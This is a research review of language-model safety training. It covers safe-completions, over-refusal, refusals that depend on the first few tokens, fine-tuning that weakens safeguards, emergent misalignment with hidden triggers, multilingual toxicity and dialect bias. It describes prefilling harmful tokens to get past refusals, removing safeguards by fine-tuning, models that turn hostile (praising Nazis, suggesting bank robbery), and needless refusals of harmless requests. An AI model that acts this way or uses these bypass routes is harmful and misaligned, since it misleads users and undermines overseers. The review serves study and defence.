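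To isolate the effect of safe-completions, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each, and had another model grade the replies. The version trained with safe-completions gave safer replies when the user's intention was unclear. When the intention was plainly innocent or malicious, its replies were about as safe as the other version's. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2.

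Human reviewers are a better check because they did not see OpenAI's policy. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about crime and other illicit behaviour. "Preferred as more helpful" is the share of comparisons that each model won, excluding ties.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
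| Preferred as more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, shown in the first two columns, safety improved modestly and helpfulness improved substantially. The share of replies that reviewers rated as clearly unsafe fell by a third, which suggests that the remaining failures were also milder. That share was half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may explain only part of the improvement.

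Most of this evidence concerns dangerous information. More than half of the 9,000 prompts were about illicit behaviour, and the human reviewers judged only those. The controlled comparison also showed a gain for malicious requests involving hate speech, one of the few signs that the choice of objective affects hateful output in a modern assistant. For malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the new method did slightly worse than refusal training, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

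### The cost in over-refusal

Safe-completions were partly an attempt to reduce over-refusal, which seems to be a natural by-product of training on refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless phrases in the harmful training examples. If a model learns to refuse many requests about how to inject malicious code into a database, it may associate "inject" and "database" with refusing. It can then refuse a programmer's ordinary question about databases. Toxicity classifiers learn to associate the word "gay" with toxicity in much the same way.

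The usual remedy for needless refusals is to add harmless examples to the training data, but general ones may not contain the phrases that trigger those refusals. In one test on Llama 2, adding Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. The researchers instead extracted the trigger phrases from the harmful examples and generated harmless requests that used them. This kept needless refusals much lower with far fewer added examples, and the model still became safer against harmful prompts.

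Training less on harmful examples is a poor way to reduce over-refusal because it also makes the model less safe. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) halved the weight of these examples, and the model answered more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. But its scores on two safety tests fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. If these are shares of safe replies, failures more than tripled on the first test and rose about sixfold on the second. A method that singles out the few directions in the training updates most closely tied to refusal reduced over-refusal by a similar amount and kept the safety scores at 0.95 and 0.98. Reducing over-refusal therefore doesn't have to lower safety as much as halving the weight did.

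In reinforcement learning, the length of training matters too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for its reasoning and its final answer. The model's answers to harmful prompts became safe early, but the reasoning reward kept changing the model. Because harmless prompts shared the same limit on drift, over-refusal got worse. The safety score alone would not have shown this.

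Independent evaluators have started to measure whether models refuse harmful requests together with whether they answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that covers both. It uses four public tests and a new one that disguises harmful requests in common ways. The index isn't mainly designed to measure a model's tendency to use abusive language in ordinary conversation.

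### What developers report in 2026

Recent results from OpenAI suggest that safety and helpfulness can improve together. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, refused fewer harmless ones, and gave fewer judgemental warnings. OpenAI credits much of Astra's resistance to disguised requests to new robustness training, in which Astra learns to withstand prompts that other models design to get round its refusals. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data, so the high refusal rates were not just a result of memorising known tricks.

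These gains are not permanent. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI changed the models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to such attacks got worse (relayed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of Astra, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, a test of dangerous biological assistance. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests all along, so guardrails would have blocked them despite the gap in the model's own training.

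Abusive language has changed less. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI made this forecast by replaying past ChatGPT conversations, having the new model write the last reply and labelling the results automatically. The change from GPT-5.5 was not statistically significant. OpenAI also found no significant change between the smaller GPT-5.5 Instant and its predecessor in any category except gore and sexual content.

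Hard prompts produce far more failures. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI lists harassment scores between 0.71 and 0.82 for that model and earlier ones, so between 18% and 29% of replies broke the policy. The company chose these prompts because earlier models had done badly on them, so the figures don't represent ordinary use. The scores can also overstate failures. A hate score of 0.868, which looked like a step back, turned out to reflect requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows.

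One harassing reply in 11,600 is a low rate, but it does not measure what the training objective achieved, because OpenAI has not published the rate for the same model without its harm-reduction training. Filtered data, better instruction-following and mostly harmless users also help to keep the rate low. The controlled experiments isolate the effect of an objective much better, but their results for the newest models are about dangerous requests, except for a few such as the one on hate speech in the safe-completions study.

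## Why does further training weaken the safeguards?

Post-training changes what a model tends to write much more than what it is able to write. Preference training can leave intact the parts of a model that produce insults, and refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. Later training can therefore weaken the safeguards even if the new data is harmless, and a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for its own customers may not notice. Depending on the model and the data, a model may lose almost none of its refusals or most of them. Training on a narrow set of bad answers can also make a model write hostile replies on unrelated subjects.

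### What preference training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked out how a small base model, GPT-2 medium, produces toxic words, and then looked at what DPO had changed. Each of the model's 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 units. Every unit $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it switches on, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the model's activations $x$. The block's output is

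$$\sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero. If $x \cdot k_i$ is 3, the unit adds about three times its value vector. If it is −1, the unit adds only −0.16 times that vector. Each value vector makes some tokens more probable and others less so.

To find the units that promote toxic language, the researchers trained a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the last layer's activations. It correctly classified 94% of the test comments. They picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. One promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting just the first from the activations lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors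 contribute to toxic output.

To train the model with DPO, the researchers generated pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one pushed towards toxicity using the probe. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the model's average toxicity score was 0.208, but the toxic value vectors and the rest of the model had hardly changed. Tiny changes in many earlier units had together shifted $x$ away from the keys of the toxic units, so those units activated less.

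Lee and colleagues confirmed this by enlarging the keys of seven toxic units. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, while perplexity on ordinary text stayed about the same. This result is better evidence than the small change in the parameters, because a short round of training usually moves parameters only slightly, whatever the model learns. The researchers suspect that the penalty on drifting from the starting model favours such small, scattered changes. Still, they studied one small model, and the probe that identified the toxic units also helped create the toxic examples. Training on other examples might have changed the model differently.

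### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Assistants' refusals are also shallow in that they depend largely on the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 Chat, a Meta assistant with 7 billion parameters. It began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2% when the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model evidently learns from its training text how refusals continue, so safety training can achieve a good deal just by teaching it how to begin them.

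Safety training does seem to take this shortcut. The researchers compared the assistant's predictions with the base model's, token by token, on harmful answers to the same requests. Their predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

This matters because the probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

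where $h_1$ is the reply's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.8 in a base model, so that the harmful reply has a probability of 0.4. If safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the probability falls to 0.0008. The model now looks very safe, but anything that raises the first factor again brings the harmful reply back. In line with this, once a reply already contained a few harmful tokens, the assistants' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

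Ordinary post-training does little to teach a model to refuse beyond the opening words of a reply. People who write example replies do not start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation for the reward model to penalise.

To remedy this, Qi and colleagues deliberately wrote such unnatural examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 256 harmful requests, and in about half of the training cases the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before turning into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other abilities. When a reply already contained five harmful tokens, the original model continued with a harmful answer 42% of the time and the retrained model 3%. Retraining slightly lowered the model's score on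 a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the retrained model's safety less than the original's.

Other remedies change the order of training or add a check while the model is writing. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) carried out preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including well into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) needs no retraining. It found that a model's activations still indicate harmful content deep into a reply, most clearly at the markers that normally open an assistant's turn. A program can therefore insert such a marker partway through a reply and check the activations there for signs of harm.

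Most of this evidence concerns refusals of dangerous requests. It may not apply to insults, which can appear anywhere in a reply, or to assistants that may rely less on their opening words because they give safe partial answers instead of stock refusals. None of these studies tested either case.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) is the best-known study of how further training affects safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat directly and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, with one pass through the Alpaca instructions or a similar dataset, Dolly. They then had GPT-4 rate the models' replies to 330 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst rating before and after fine-tuning.

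| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training on questions about images had a similar effect on Llama 2 Chat, raising the rate from 0% to 18.8%. Faster training with smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most consistently. A customer who tested a fine-tuned model only for offensive language could easily miss these changes.

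Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with it. Much of the safety training's effect was on the first tokens of an answer, which helps explain both possibilities. Almost every answer in Alpaca does what the user asked, so training on it makes compliant openings more probable.

Adding safety examples to the customer's data helped only partly. With 500 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7%, down from 31.8% without them but still more than three times the original rate. Doubling the number to 1,000 brought no further improvement, with a rate of 22.1%.

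### How much depends on the model and the data

Fine-tuning weakens some models' safeguards much more than others'. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama 2 Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%, but raised the rate for Google's Gemma only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised Llama 2 Chat's rate only to 3.3%, whereas the same problems had nearly quadrupled the rate for Maini and colleagues' standard model.

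In June 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, reported larger losses in three open assistants from 2024. They fine-tuned each one on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, then repeated the training without the 20% of examples that their method rated riskiest. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Alpaca, filtered | Dolly | Dolly, filtered |
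|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 47.5% | 14.5% | 80.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 51.5% | 12.5% | 83.5% | 48.0% |

Filtering Alpaca prevented most of the damage. Filtering Dolly also helped, but the models' rates were still four to sixteen times as high as before. The 83.5% for Qwen2.5 may be a copying error, since the paper reports the same figures on all three safety tests for Llama 3 with a different filter.

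The filter uses a direction in the model's activations, much as steering does. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. The result, scaled to length 1, is a "compliance" direction $v$. Each training example then gets the score

$$\bigl(h(y') - h(y)\bigr) \cdot v,$$

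where $h(y')$ stands for the average activations over the example's answer and $h(y)$ for those over the answer the model would have given itself. A high score means that the example pulls the model towards compliance. To save computation, the researchers estimated $h(y)$ from the end of the prompt instead of generating an answer.

The attack success rate depended heavily on the choice of examples. After training on 1,000 random examples from Dolly, Llama 3.1 had a rate of 13%. With the 1,000 highest-scoring examples the rate was 85%, and with the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones it was 1.5%, lower than before training. The riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers. An ordinary guardrail such as Llama Guard 3 can't replace this score, because it detects harmful text and Dolly contains hardly any. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard 3 rated safest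 raised the rate to 48%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, after harmless fine-tuning, the activations of Llama 3 still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but had moved towards compliance. The model could apparently still recognise a harmful request but had become more likely to carry it out. As in Lee and colleagues' study, training changed the model's behaviour but left its underlying knowledge largely unchanged.

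### A defence during fine-tuning

If the first few tokens matter most, a developer can try to protect them. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues replaces the usual fine-tuning loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. In effect, this multiplies the ordinary update for each token by a weight. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become 2.7 times as probable as before, its weight is about 0.24 if it is the third token of the reply and 0.95 if it is the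 thirtieth. The model can therefore learn the new task almost normally, as long as it does not change how it begins.

The table shows results for Llama 2 Chat, which had a harmful-reply rate of 1.5% before any of this training. The task scores use different measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Harmful replies, ordinary | Harmful replies, protected | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
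|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The defence worked well for the first two tasks and reduced performance very little. For mathematics it lowered accuracy by more than four points and prevented hardly any harm, because fine-tuning on mathematics did little harm without it. A developer would do well to measure the damage from ordinary fine-tuning before applying the defence.

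A more radical option is to train on safety examples and the customer's data at the same time. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 mathematics problems. Training on the safety examples first and the mathematics second gave a harmfulness score of 4.9 and an accuracy of 42.8%. Training the base model on both at once lowered the harmfulness score to 0.9 and raised accuracy to 47.6%. However, the two goals pulled the parameters in opposite directions in over a third of the updates the researchers compared, and they then developed a method that uses a second, safety-trained model to reduce the conflict.

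### When bad advice makes a model hostile

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task to unrelated subjects, is a different problem from lost refusals. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

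Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so lost safety training cannot be the main cause. Misalignment rates vary a lot between experiments. In one that Wang and colleagues cite, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while almost always remaining coherent.

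Further training can lead to abusive output even when the training data contains no abuse. Toxicity filters aren't designed to remove insecure code or wrong instructions for changing a tyre. But the share of bad data matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice was wrong, whereas with code the share had to reach 75%.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. This tool breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary web text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate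 many characters, including villains, and that making a villain more prominent is an easy way to make bad advice more probable, but also brings out the villain's other habits.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that pretraining data has some influence, but does not show that removing such stories would help.

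Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two alternatives to the persona account, one based on the intentions that the training data implies and the other on the training process itself. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises evidence that behaving badly in general is a more stable solution than behaving badly on one task, and fits the training data better. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is uneven, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will later answer badly.

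*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also raises some doubt about how robust the effect is. Narrow fine-tuning did cause misalignment, but the result was highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in reply length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to fix the models almost at once. After the researchers corrected for this, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

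### Remedies that standard tests overrate

Wang and colleagues reported that after training on just 120 examples of secure code, their misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well. Dubiński and colleagues agree that good data helps, but found that it can leave some misalignment that the usual tests don't detect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string.

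An everyday topic can also be the trigger. The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. The model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the Python format. That was still about ten times the rate without that format.

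The leading defence, according to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), is inoculation prompting, the method that had reduced abuse in a model trained on toxic Reddit replies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment. But the prompt can later trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they used the same prompt in tests on other subjects, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when the model had been trained on its own false answers instead of another model's, which is closer to how developers do reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment with insecure code, even a harmless prompt about seeking the truth brought some misalignment back.

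*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the inoculation earlier, before the model was trained on the bad data. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the misalignment rate on other subjects was 17%, compared with 41% without inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked about as well on other subjects and better on the risky advice itself.

These remedies are still worth using, since they reduce misalignment in most conversations. But a developer who tests only with standard questions will overestimate how well they work. Real training data nearly always mixes good and bad examples, so hidden triggers of this kind could also arise by accident.

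### Hosted models and open weights

A developer's control over this depends on who does the fine-tuning. If a customer uses a hosted service, the developer keeps the model's parameters and runs the training, so it can screen the customer's data, add safety examples, protect the first few tokens and test the result before anyone uses it. It can also keep a guardrail running afterwards, which the fine-tuning does not affect.

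Screening is the weakest of these measures. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues ran several tools on 100 plainly harmful answers. Perspective flagged 17, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 21, and GPT-4 with detailed instructions flagged all 100. Better screening is therefore possible, but it would not stop the damage done by training on Alpaca or Dolly, which contain little harmful material. For this reason, the researchers advise customers to do their own safety testing. A company that turns a general assistant into a tutor for schoolchildren, for example, should not assume that the original safeguards still work.

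When a model's weights are openly released, anyone can download them and retrain the model on their own computers. The developer can recommend a safer training method or require safety tests in the licence, but it has no technical way to enforce either, and users can leave out a separate guardrail. People can also deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less data than building them did.

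Open-weight models therefore have to get most of their protection from training done before release. Filtering training data can durably keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model, and safety pretraining made refusals in small models more resistant to harmless fine-tuning. Neither result shows that a developer can release a model that stays polite after someone else retrains it.

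## Do the gains hold across languages, dialects, roles and long conversations?

A model's safeguards can also fail without retraining, when people use it in ways that its safety training did not cover. That training has focused on English. It also lowers toxicity in other languages, but least in those the model has seen little of. Training on human feedback has made models describe African Americans more favourably, but has not stopped them from judging people by their dialect. Asking a model to play a character can make it several times as toxic, and a long conversation gives it more chances to encourage something harmful.

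### Toxic wording in 17 languages

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* measures toxic wording with 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages. Each prompt is the first half of a web document and averages about 400 tokens, compared with about a dozen in RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers tested 62 models on a sample of the prompts, without the guardrails that companies add to their products. Perspective scored continuations of up to 512 tokens.

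Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281, and models with post-training scored clearly lower. Models post-trained only on example replies scored about the same as those that also had preference training. Scores were also similar among models that learned from the same preference data by different methods, such as PPO and DPO. The researchers suggest that the data may matter more than the method.

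They then compared languages that have a lot of text and language technology with languages that have less. The table shows average toxicity and, in brackets, the share of prompts for which at least one of ten continuations was toxic. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an early ChatGPT model, and the other two are open models trained on many languages.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
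| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 (26%) | 0.207 (29%) | 0.216 (27%) |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 (34%) | 0.203 (35%) | 0.212 (39%) |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 0.182 (34%) | 0.169 (29%) | 0.222 (42%) |

All three models had their highest average in the low-resource group, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo the difference was small, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation hardly changed. The test covers only languages that Perspective can score, so "low-resource" means low relative to the other languages tested. Most of the world's languages are left out, including those where a model's safeguards are probably weakest.

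Toxicity varied more between individual languages. All the multilingual models wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech, and had their lowest toxicity scores in Russian and Dutch. Machine-translated prompts could explain part of this, but cannot be the main reason. The researchers added them in nine languages where they found too few toxic web pages, and those nine include both Czech and Dutch but not Hindi. Perspective's accuracy may also vary between languages, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ratings.

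Testing only in English can lead a developer to choose a model that is more toxic in other languages. Researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemma 7B, one trained on human preferences and the other on preferences from an AI model, both in English only. The version trained on AI preferences was the less toxic of the two in English but the more toxic in the other languages tested. The versions also differed in training method, so the source of the preferences may not explain the results.

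### How English training reduces toxicity in other languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested more directly whether English training carries over. They trained base models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, all in English. They gave each model about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages and scored 25 continuations per prompt with Perspective. The table shows averages over all the languages. Here, a separate model computed the perplexity of the continuations, and a higher value means less fluent text.

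| Model | Probability of toxicity, before | After | Perplexity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

These are large reductions for a method that needs no translated data. The text became somewhat less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers updated under 2% of those models' parameters to save computation. Scores on general tests barely changed in the one model and four languages the researchers checked.

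Training can make a model's output less toxic without making it harmless. In one example, the prompt was a threat to kill gay people. Before training, mGPT continued it with an insult in Spanish and a threat against their families in Chinese. After training, the Spanish continuation was a news report about a death, but the speaker in the Chinese continuation still promised to judge them.

The proposed explanation builds on Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO makes a model's toxic units activate less without removing them. Each unit has a key vector, which determines when it switches on, and a value vector, which promotes certain words. Li, Yong and Bach found that both vectors work across languages in mGPT. A single value vector can promote words about propaganda and corruption in both Latin and Cyrillic script. If a Spanish threat produces nearly the same activations as its English translation,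 both sentences switch on the same units, so English training that shifts the activations away from those keys should also work in Spanish.

To test this, the researchers used a probe trained on English comments to find 100 value vectors associated with toxicity. English prompts activated 36 of the corresponding units. Lowering the activations of these 36 units, out of 196,608 in the model, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Toxic prompts in many languages activated these units before DPO, but activated them much less afterwards.

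This is good evidence that the languages share a mechanism, at least in mGPT, the only model the researchers examined this closely. However, they used English to find the units, so they could have missed any that produce abuse only in, say, Korean. They also did not analyse insults specific to one culture, which English examples seem least likely to cover.

### Where the transfer is weak

Toxicity in mGPT fell by the smallest percentage in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The explanation above predicts weaker transfer when a sentence and its English translation produce different activations. Li, Yong and Bach measured this with 200 prompts that existed in every language. For each prompt, they checked whether the English sentence with the most similar activations was its translation. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where the two matched more often (correlation 0.73).

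Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures. They are related to English, but mGPT was also trained on more text in them than in the four languages with the weakest transfer. With so few languages, it is hard to separate these two effects. A shared script is evidently not enough for strong transfer, since Czech did worse even though it uses the Latin alphabet, as English does.

Refusals seem to transfer to other languages less well than polite wording does. Li, Yong and Bach cite several studies in which safeguards against malicious requests carried over poorly, even to Chinese, which has plenty of training text. One possible reason is that a refusal depends heavily on its first few words. Training in English makes "I cannot" more probable, but may do little to raise the probability of the equivalent words in another language. A company offering a chatbot in Hindi should therefore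 test both its wording and its refusals in Hindi.

### Judging people by their dialect

A model's output can be polite in every language and still show prejudice. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched-guise test from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and say what they think of the speakers. The researchers gave language models tweets instead, including 2,019 in African American English with translations into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

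The researchers put each tweet $t$ into a prompt $v(t)$, such as "a person who says *t* tends to be", and looked up

$$P(x \mid v(t)),$$

the probability that the model gives to a word $x$ as the continuation. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.02 after the African American English version and 0.01 after the standard one, the model would associate laziness more with the first speaker. The prompts never mention race, and the two tweets mean the same, so the difference must come from the dialect. The researchers also used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since real applicants don't write the same things, and got similar results.

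Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the five that Americans most often chose to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so non-standard spelling or grammar alone does not explain the associations.

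The prejudice also affected decisions. The models associated speakers of African American English less with occupations in general, and least with ones that need a degree, such as psychologist and professor. The occupations they associated most with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical criminal trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

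The percentages show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they do not predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case this way. If a company uses a model to screen applicants' writing, dialect could affect the results even if the company never tells the model anyone's race.

### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see whether post-training helps. They tested which adjectives each model associated with African Americans when the group was named and, separately, with the writers of the tweets. People had rated how favourable each adjective was, from −2 to 2, and the table shows the average ratings of the adjectives each model associated most strongly.

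| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| A tweet in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, open stereotypes about African Americans became much more favourable, while the change in covert ones, which appear in the model's responses to their dialect, was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice instead of removing it. The increase in the strength of the covert prejudice was not significant either, so the comparison does not support their further claim that feedback makes it stronger. The gap between open and covert stereotypes grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1, almost entirely because the open ones improved. The two models also differ in more than human feedback, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the feedback.

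The difference probably arises because developers look for open racism. Raters can recognise a racist statement and mark it down, but Hofmann and colleagues note that common preference datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat two dialects equally. Preference training may even favour one dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often preferred standard English and were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less open prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

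In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three assistants from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. They still rated the versions in African American English worse, and the gap grew when both versions appeared together. This matters for hiring, where a model may have to rank applicants. The pattern was less consistent across other versions of Llama.

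Stating which dialect a tweet was in made the bias worse, although the earlier finding was that models produce kinder output when the subject is explicit. The earlier prompts named African Americans, while these named the dialect, and a model may have learned to avoid bias only when the prompt names the group.

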